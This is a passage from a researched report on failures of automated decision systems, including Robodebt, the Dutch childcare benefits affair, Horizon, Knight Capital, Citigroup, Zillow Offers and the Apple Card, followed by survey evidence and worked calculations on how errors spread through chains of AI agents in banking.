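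Recognised parents have received an average of just over €40,000, which implies a total of about €1.7 billion. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000, but many lost more. About 19,000 had applied for additional damages by March 2026, and 3,300 had received them. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that Palmen, by now the state secretary in charge of redress, warned in September that one of the main routes was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target.

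The State may have to pay more compensation. On 25 November 2026 the court in The Hague held it liable for the harm to the mother's three children as well. Members of parliament took up the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children's claims will not automatically succeed.

### Horizon and the missing money

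Horizon made no decisions about anybody. It was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the British Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon added up the recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. The subpostmaster then counted what was there:

shortfall = amount Horizon expected − amount counted.

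A shortfall can result from theft or from an error in the expected amount. In 2015 a worker at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not clear, the worker pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed that £32,000 had arrived instead of £8,000, which created a shortfall of £24,000 even though no money was missing.

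The Post Office generally treated shortfalls as the subpostmaster's debt. Subpostmasters could not register a dispute on screen in Horizon, and they had to declare the accounts correct to begin the next trading period. Many made up the difference from their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not match the cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

The Post Office did not honestly search for the cause of the shortfalls. It investigated them itself and brought many of the prosecutions, although it was also the supposed victim. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs. Its staff could also change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years. Automation bias may have played a part, but the Post Office also stood to recover money.

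The criminal courts might have caught the mistakes, but a change in the law made this harder. Since 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had needed to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters needed that evidence to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had nearly all of it. The presumption may be reasonable for a speedometer, but a large accounting system can work correctly in most branches on most days and still record one transfer wrongly.

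In a civil dispute that the Post Office settled in 2004, an independent expert judged the Horizon equipment at one branch to be defective. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The High Court did not rule until December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

### What the Post Office Inquiry has published

Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Far more lost money. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in redress and 87 per cent of claims had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The average is a little under £124,000 each, but the amounts vary greatly. The government has also agreed to let an independent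 reviewer re-examine cases where people accepted a fixed sum that undervalued their losses. The redress scheme for people with convictions closes to new claims in July 2027.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and redress. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the Inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what happened to them. At least 59 others considered suicide. The Inquiry criticised the Post Office and the government for an unnecessarily adversarial approach to redress. It recommended that ministers define "full and fair" redress as what a civil court would award.

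Volume 1 does not settle who knew about the faults and when. The Inquiry has left that to the rest of its report, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* explained in June 2026 that this could not be published before September and would probably take longer. Police are waiting for it before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that there has also been slow progress in reviewing about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters for benefit fraud, which the government's benefits department brought with the Post Office's support.

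### Three systems and one burden of proof

The three systems had little in common technically.

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system calculated | Average income per fortnight | Risk that an application was wrong | Cash and stock a branch should hold |
| How officials used it | As proof of a debt | As a reason to investigate | As proof of a loss |
| Missing human check | Asking the employer | Testing the reason for the suspicion | Looking for a fault in the accounts |
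| What the person had to prove | Past earnings, fortnight by fortnight | Payment of their full share of costs | A fault in a system they couldn't inspect |
| From early warning to turning point | 2014 to 2019 | 2017 to 2019 | 2004 to 2019 |

Robodebt is the clearest example of the poor replacement of human judgement, because a simple rule replaced officers who had known to ask when the money was earned. The Dutch model was a black box to the caseworkers who used it. In the Horizon case, people still made every decision to demand money or prosecute, so the system did not replace human judgement as Robodebt did, but subpostmasters could not reconstruct the figures used against them.

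In all three cases, the organisation also moved the burden of proof onto the person with the poorest records. An error rate that would be tolerable in a system that only prompts questions becomes dangerous when the organisation treats silence, a lost payslip or a missing receipt as an admission. In the 2015 Australian trials, 60 per cent of people did not respond, and many of them had probably moved house or not understood the letter.

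### Did institutions cause the harm?

When the first volume on Horizon came out, the Post Office (2025) published a statement in which its chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". Many critics of these scandals go further and argue that institutions were the main cause and the technology was incidental.

Robodebt fits this view best. The software mostly did what its designers wanted, and officials had legal advice against the design. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff raised debts from the same tax data when people didn't reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, only two of which deal directly with automated decisions. One is for a clear route to review, plain explanations and published business rules, and the other is for a body to audit automated systems. Most of the rest concern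 matters such as legal advice, Cabinet papers, the treatment of benefit recipients and the powers of the Ombudsman.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is also only partly a case of harm from a black-box system. Redress covers benefits going back to 2005, eight years before the tax authority introduced its risk model, and much of the harm began with human investigators who suspected whole childcare agencies of fraud. Nobody has established what share of the victims the model selected. Even if the authority had fully explained every risk score, the recovery rule would still have required parents to repay a full year's benefit over one missing receipt.

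But automation contributed more in Australia than this argument implies. Compliance officers had used averaging for years on a small scale without a national scandal. Robodebt applied it to hundreds of thousands of people because the department expected the process to need hardly any staff, which made it seem worthwhile to pursue debts that no officer would have had time to investigate. When the online system failed, the department had to hire many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which removed much of the financial case for the scheme.

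Horizon is the hardest case for the institutional view. The Post Office would have accused far fewer innocent people if its software had been reliable, but it could also have done much less damage with the same faulty software if it had investigated shortfalls properly. Most of the harm required both failures, so neither is clearly the main cause. The institutional failure better explains why the harm lasted so long, because the Post Office concealed the software's faults from the courts.

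The evidence from the three cases suggests that institutions largely determined how severe the harm was and how long it continued, while the technology affected how many people were harmed and how easily they could see what had gone wrong. So even an agency with good lawyers and an independent complaints system would still need to test its software.

Inquiries are also likely to favour institutional explanations because they rely mainly on witnesses and documents. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and the Post Office Inquiry 298, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. Such evidence is very good for establishing who received a legal warning and what they did with it, but less useful for estimating how many debts a different algorithm would have got wrong.

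### How often similar systems fail

Inquiries are best at establishing the order of events. Without the power to demand internal papers, nobody outside the Australian government could have shown that income averaging disappeared from the Cabinet proposal within weeks of a memo saying the law would have to change. Inquiries can also assign responsibility, but their findings depend on the question they are asked. Of the six people referred over Robodebt, two were found to have met the legal definition of corrupt conduct, which doesn't mean that the other four did nothing wrong.

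Inquiries follow catastrophes, so they cannot show how often automated systems fail, and they miss failures that stay hidden. Amato went to court and subpostmasters campaigned for two decades, but an inquiry has no record of someone who quietly pays a false debt of A$300.

Further investigation has already found more cases. After the Horizon scandal became widely known, the consultancy Kroll found in 2024 that Capture, accounting software that some Post Office branches used from 1992, was probably faulty too. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into other software that branches had used before Horizon.

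The office of Australia's Ombudsman accepted officials' assurances about Robodebt in 2017. In 2026, the Ombudsman was much more sceptical about an algorithm that determines how much home care the state will fund for an older person. Assessors enter the facts but cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, relaying a report in The Guardian, says the Ombudsman called the tool a black box and its results unfair. Since July, assessors have been able to refer mistakes to the health department, but the Ombudsman doubts this is enough. The department had not followed the Robodebt commission's recommendations on transparency.

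## Case reports from trading, home buying and consumer credit

Public inquiries into private firms are rare, so when automation goes wrong at a bank or a broker, the best records are usually regulators' notices, company announcements and court documents.

### Knight Capital and the orders that never stopped

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about 10 per cent of trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software built up unwanted positions in about 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

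Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

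In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and kept trading after it had filled each order. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and having sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. A clerk filling an order by hand would stop at the right number without being told to, but Knight's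 software depended on a piece of code to do this, and Knight had moved that code seven years earlier.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had already sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Some of those who did might not have recognised the name, because Knight had stopped using the function nine years before.

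Knight also had no automatic way to stop the router and did not compare the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no control blocked orders when the account went over. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

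Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They guessed that the new code was causing it, which was understandable because that code was the most recent change. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

For those 45 minutes, the router was a black box to the people who had to stop its trades, even though it ran ordinary code that Knight's programmers could read. An automatic cut-off would have helped more than a more interpretable program, because it works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Knight already had such a cut-off for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

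In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup, a person checked the order three times before it reached the market. Two British regulators reconstructed the error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the firm's safety and soundness.

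On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader first checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, which the system calculates by multiplying the units by a price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system had used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader, who expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

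A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once. The most useful warning should have given the total value of the basket, but without the price feed it stated only that the value "cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft blocks. A last box showed the true value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

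The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 stock orders.

| Outcome | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never stopped automatically | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value. Some of this was luck, since the seven orders in the second row failed only because data were missing and markets had closed for a holiday. The trading algorithm also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. One European share index fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it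 a total of £61.6 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price moved by 15 per cent. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and did not review it again until after the error.

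The people monitoring trades did no better than the trader. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. It was busy calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate team's software filtered out nearly all of the alerts that team should have seen, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

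At 09:07 the trader looked at a different screen and found the mistake. The trader expected the screen to show that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed a rapidly growing bet of $800 million on falling prices. The 711 warnings had not alerted the trader to the mistake, but this one figure did because it clearly contradicted what the trader expected.

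The trader showed automation bias by relying on the faulty value field when other figures on the screen contradicted it. But traders had also learned to ignore the warnings. During a smaller error in November 2020, a trader in the same business had closed the same kind of pop-up, and explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. If nearly all such pop-ups are harmless, a trader who overrides every one is rarely wrong. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring these overrides, so although the firm's procedures included a human check, it could not tell whether traders read what they were approving.

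### Zillow's forecasts and its managers' targets

Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business because home prices were far harder to forecast than it had expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million. It also planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff (Michigan Public, 2021).

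Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the company's forecasts, telling investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", as Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports. On the same call, Zillow Group (2021) said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. Its return on each home had swung from a gain of 5.76 per cent to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent, although it had aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even.

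Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes court documents alleging that earlier in 2021 the model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its targets for buying homes.

Shareholders later sued over what the managers did next, and their allegations appear in court orders that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. At first, an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts set the offers together. Then, in a programme called Project Ketchup, managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7 per cent to catch up with competitors. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. Zillow also gave contractors less work and paid them lower rates. Many then turned down its jobs, and unrenovated homes piled up. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow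 bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032.

It is hard to separate the model's errors from the managers' decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the algorithm calculates that Zillow would break even on a home at $400,000, and managers raise the offer by 7 per cent to $428,000. If the algorithm is right, Zillow loses $28,000 because of the managers. If the algorithm has also overvalued the home by $20,000, Zillow loses $48,000, and its accounts show only the total.

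The real figures allow only a rough comparison. The $304 million write-down was about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter. Inman reports that the company hoped to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the write-down was about 8 per cent of a typical price. The court orders give only the largest increase managers allegedly made, 7 per cent, which is slightly less than that. If managers usually added the full 7 per cent, their decisions could account for most of the write-down, but if they usually added 1 or 2 per cent, most of it came from the forecasts.

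Zillow had some reason to raise its offers, because the model's estimates had recently been too low. But a general increase meant to speed up purchases is not an informational override, because it isn't based on facts about the particular home. Buying faster also made any forecasting error more expensive, because the same average loss applied to more homes. The backlog meant Zillow had to hold homes for longer, which left it more exposed if prices stopped rising.

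A home-buying company can lose money even if its pricing model is right on average, because owners can turn down low offers and accept high ones. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000 and, based on its model, the company offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half. If owners know what their homes are worth, they accept only the higher offers, and the company overpays by $20,000 on each home it buys. A person who inspected each home might avoid some of these mistakes, but inspections would make it harder to buy thousands of homes a month.

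Each side had a reason to prefer its own explanation. An unpredictable market was less embarrassing for Zillow than a reckless drive to buy homes, while the shareholders needed to show that the company had misled them. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and argued that the venture "simply did not work out", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. In October 2026, three weeks after the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. The settlement still needs court approval, as Bishop (2026) notes in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. If the court approves it, the allegations about Project Ketchup will not be tested at trial.

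### The Apple Card and unexplained credit limits

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got one and how much they could borrow. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar experience, and people argued publicly about whether the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

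The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or as a side effect of the bank's rules.

The bank could give the regulator its reasons, such as missed payments, existing debts or income, for every decision that people had complained about. Couples who shared their finances typically had different credit records, for example because only one spouse's name might be on the mortgage. The model's decisions were therefore a black box to customers, though not to the bank or the regulator. Even the agent handling the entrepreneur's question couldn't explain the limit. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit, but not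 for setting a low limit.

If the model had been biased, some women would have received too little credit, but the opacity harmed customers even if every decision was correct. Customers could not tell whether a low limit came from their sex, a short credit history or a mistake in their records, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5 per cent of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, about 20,000 of the 400,000 applicants would have had such an error. Some of them may have received a low limit because of an error they could easily have corrected if they had known about it.

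This harm was fairly easy to reduce. The bank dropped the six-month wait within days of the complaints, and the card's website now describes the information the bank uses. In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs began offering some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for improving their credit. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for a card.

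The bank also reviewed the files of the two women in the best-known complaints and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The original limits may have been too cautious, or the bank may only have wanted to end the bad publicity.

The department's analysis is good evidence against the specific accusation, but it doesn't show that the card was fair to women in every sense. The department compared the terms that similar applicants received, not how well they later repaid. On the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied, comparing applicants with the same credit characteristics could have missed the signs that women were overcharged for their risk. The department warns that lawful factors such as income and credit history can carry the effects of past discrimination into today's scores.

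Returning these decisions to staff would not clearly improve them. Before Congress outlawed sex discrimination in lending in the 1970s, credit managers who relied on "judgment" or "intuition" often assumed that women could not manage money, and typically made them find a man to co-sign. In recent examinations of other lenders, the department had found that some gave staff too much discretion over loans.

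### What publicised failures leave out

Citigroup and Knight both had other accidents before their best-known failures. The investigation into Citigroup's 2022 error led the Prudential Regulation Authority to describe earlier incidents there that had attracted much less attention. In May 2018, the firm sent a large purchase to an exchange without the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. In May 2021, a software change accidentally switched off a control against duplicate orders, and Citigroup generated more than a million orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second. This was much like Knight's best-known failure, but staff ended it within 18 minutes of the exchange noticing the problem. Knight's earlier accident was in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to trade and lost nearly $7.5 million.

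Small failures are therefore probably much more common than famous ones. But these cases, like the public inquiries, can't show how often systems fail, because regulators don't publish notices when a router works properly or a hard block cancels a mistyped order.

Publicised cases also tend to involve harm that is sudden and easy to see. In the cases here, share prices jumped, a company announced a huge write-down, or somebody with a large audience complained. The department noted that the people who first raised concerns about the Apple Card generally had no trouble getting credit elsewhere. If a lender wrongly refuses self-employed electricians one at a time, there may be no event for a journalist or regulator to notice.

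The official accounts of the two trading cases are biased towards missing controls, because the regulators were enforcing rules about controls. After an accident, it is easier to identify a check that would have prevented it than to say which of many possible checks the firm should have added beforehand. A firm that only copied the missing checks might repeat a mistake for which the SEC criticised Knight. After the 2011 accident, Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

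Official accounts are also slow to appear. The SEC published its order on Knight 14 months after the event, New York's report took 16 months, and the British notices took two years. None of the four cases involves an AI agent, or a lending model that lost money on its loans. There seems to be no comparable official account yet of a financial loss caused by an AI lending model or agent in 2025 or 2026. The lack of one is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because at the same pace a regulator's account of a failure in late 2026 would not appear until 2028.

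## Surveys and tests of linked AI systems in finance

There is no official account of a loss caused by an AI agent, so the evidence about linked systems comes mainly from surveys, simulations and tests. The surveys show that many firms use agents to help staff, but very few let agents act on their own.

### Two UK surveys, two years apart

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition of a survey that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The third edition, published in 2024, has the same title.

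| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered in full |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Highest level of autonomy | 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous | 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents |
| Firms' understanding of their AI | 34% complete, 46% partial | 77% relied on deep technical understanding of their own systems, 24% of suppliers' systems |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |

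The two figures of 2 per cent measure different things, so they do not show that nothing has changed. The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses. The 2026 figure is a share of 105 firms, or about two firms, and covers only agents. A conventional model that approves loans with nobody involved, as Upstart's do, could count as fully autonomous in 2024 but would fall outside the 2026 figure because it is not an agent.

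The answers about understanding don't show a trend either. In 2024 firms rated their understanding of their AI as a whole, while the 2026 figures, from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), separate firms' own systems from those they buy. Both surveys suggest that firms understand bought systems much less well than their own. This matters more now because outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35 per cent, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). For such systems, 81 per cent of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

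Even the rise in AI use from 75 to 86 per cent is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full had agents that supported people's decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22 per cent had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within a year, to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Agents for office work and coding were the most common.

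CIO Dive reports a seemingly contradictory result from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group. In the group's June 2026 report, 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93 per cent of those firms gave the agents autonomy, or about 58 per cent of all the firms. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" has no fixed meaning. If it includes acting within fixed rules, the British figure is at least 46 per cent.

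The percentage of firms using AI is also a poor guide to how many decisions are automated. The ten largest users in the British survey accounted for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems and 62 per cent of the highly important ones. If a few very large banks let agents approve loans, the percentage of firms doing so would barely change, but millions of customers could be affected.

### What bank executives expect by 2031

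The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 76 per cent expected "autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031". Only 10 per cent said their banks already used AI that way, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026).

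Public accounts of the survey paraphrase the question differently. SAS (2026) says in the headline summary of a German announcement that three-quarters of banks consider autonomous decisions in risk management likely in the medium term. A bank may consider a change likely without having a plan or budget for it. "At scale" is also vague, since one executive might take it to mean most credit decisions and another a single product.

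Microsoft and the software company SAS sponsored the research, and both sell systems of this kind. SAS also sells tools for managing AI risk, so it benefits from both of the survey's main messages, that banks will automate and that their controls are not ready. This is a reason to give more weight to what banks reported doing than to what they predicted, though it doesn't make the figures false.

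Some of the answers about current practice are worrying. Only 18 per cent of the executives said their bank had fully working governance processes for AI models, and 19 per cent said it had real-time monitoring for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Forty-two per cent said their bank had no defined "kill switch" to turn off a model that crosses preset limits. Knight Capital lacked an equivalent control in 2012. Sixty-three per cent said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain. Rudin would reply that they should first check whether the explainable model does perform worse.

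The two surveys are compatible. Few British firms expect agents to approve outcomes for customers within a year, while most of the executives expect AI of some kind to decide on credit or risk within five years. Hyper-automation of a whole process is still mostly expected rather than in use, although banks such as TD and Westpac have already linked several steps.

### How an error passes along a chain

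Suppose the electrician earns $60,000 a year and her debt payments would be $24,000, or 40 per cent of her income. An agent reading her bank statements misses one account and records her income as $48,000. Another agent correctly calculates that the payments are 50 per cent of this figure. A third correctly applies the bank's limit of 45 per cent, and a fourth writes her a clear and polite refusal.

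Only one step went wrong, and the other three would pass any test run on them separately. If she complains, the letters team can show that the letter matched the decision, and the credit team can show that the decision followed the policy, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the bank should have refused her. A loan officer handling the whole file might have noticed the high ratio and remembered the other account.

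The bank can also lose its ability to recover. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, argue that a process can become fragile even when each step is safe to automate by itself, because dependencies multiply and staff forget how to do the work by hand. The three researchers, who work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, call this automation debt. They measure it as

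ρ = working time in automated steps / working time in all steps.

They recommend a warning when ρ reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires a person at some step. In their example, a loan process has five steps. If all five are automated, ρ is 1 and the warning applies. If regulation requires a person to supervise the underwriting, ρ falls to 0.80 and the exception applies, so there is no warning.

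Measuring a whole process instead of approving one step at a time is useful, but the exception is too generous, because a legal requirement for a supervisor doesn't guarantee that the supervisor has time to look at the cases. The researchers' separate score for lost resilience is also too generous. A loan-approval job with no manual fallback, poor detection of new threats and three other systems depending on it scores about 0.61, which is under their limit of 0.70. In their British example, loan approval keeps a human supervisor because of its regulatory risk. The weights are the laboratory's own judgement, and the researchers illustrate the method on stylised jobs, so it is a proposal and not evidence of how often chains fail.

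### Why reviewers cannot keep up

Errors also accumulate. In an invented process with six independent steps, each of which is right 99 per cent of the time, the share of cases with at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059.

A bank that handles 100,000 cases a month would therefore have about 5,850 with an error. Keeping errors to 1 per cent of cases would require each step to be right about 99.83 per cent of the time.

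Suppose the bank employs ten reviewers, who each work 150 hours a month and check ten cases an hour. Together they can check 15,000 cases a month, or 15 per cent. Checking every case would take 67 reviewers. Six minutes is also a short time for a case. Chen and colleagues studied Chinese loan officers who spent about 30 minutes talking to each applicant. At that speed, the ten reviewers could check only 3 per cent of cases.

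The table shows how many errors would remain under different arrangements, assuming that reviewers correct every error they see.

| Arrangement | Cases still wrong |
|---|---|
| No review | 5,850 |
| Reviewers see 15% of cases, chosen at random | 4,970 |
| Reviewers see 15% of cases, chosen so that they include half the errors | 2,925 |
| A second AI checks every case and catches 30% of errors | 4,095 |
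| A second AI checks every case and catches 90% of errors | 585 |

Choosing the right cases to review helps far more than adding a few reviewers. In the table, even a mediocre automatic checker corrects more cases than ten people looking at random, although false alarms are not counted. The checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If both use the same language model, they may misread the same payslip, and the 90 per cent that the bank measured on ordinary errors could be closer to 30 per cent on errors the two systems share.

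The 5.9 per cent figure also assumes that the six steps fail independently. Real steps share documents, data and often a model, so their errors tend to fall on the same cases. In the extreme case, if one application in every hundred contained an unreadable document that made all six steps fail, only 1,000 cases would be wrong instead of 5,850. All six steps would be wrong in each of those cases, so there would be no correct result to contradict the wrong ones. An error passed from one step to the next, like the electrician's income, doesn't change the 5.9 per cent, because the calculation already counts that case as wrong.

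Many errors can also occur at the same time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, who are industry experts, worried that suppliers change their models at short notice and that many firms could be affected at once. If a bad update raised the number of wrong cases in one month from 4,000 to 26,000, a random check of 15 per cent would find about 3,900 errors instead of the usual 600, and the bank would soon know something was wrong. But checking all 100,000 cases would take its reviewers nearly seven months. Random checks are therefore better at revealing a general failure than at protecting each customer from it.

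The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several firms said their usual way of validating a model, which relies on understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. Firms also questioned keeping a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. This is close to London's case for judging a system by its reliability, but this approach works only if firms do the monitoring. In the 2026 survey, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, which were less common than checks before launch.

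### When many lenders share a model

When one bank makes errors, a customer can at least go to another bank. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, predicts that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the financial system.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in ten. Even if they shared a better model that wrongly refused only 5 per cent, all five would refuse 5,000 of every 100,000 good applicants. Real lenders fall between these extremes, because they make their own decisions but often buy the same credit records.

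This reliance on one system is called algorithmic monoculture. In a 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled its effects on firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. They proved that a shared algorithm can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own staff and nothing unusual happens.

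In a small lending example, two lenders want the one exceptional borrower in a large pool, and chance decides which of them chooses first. Each lender's officers pick the right borrower 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other lender's officers. A model that both lenders can buy is right 80 per cent of the time. The table gives a lender's chance of getting the borrower.

| | Rival uses officers | Rival uses the model |
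|---|---|---|
| Lender uses officers | 42% | 36% |
| Lender uses the model | 56% | 40% |

Each lender does better with the model whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of getting the borrower, down from 42 per cent when both used officers. The chance falls because both lenders miss the borrower whenever the shared model does, whereas officers at one lender may spot a borrower that officers at the other miss. In this example, both lenders would gain from sharing a model that was right more than 84 per cent of the time.

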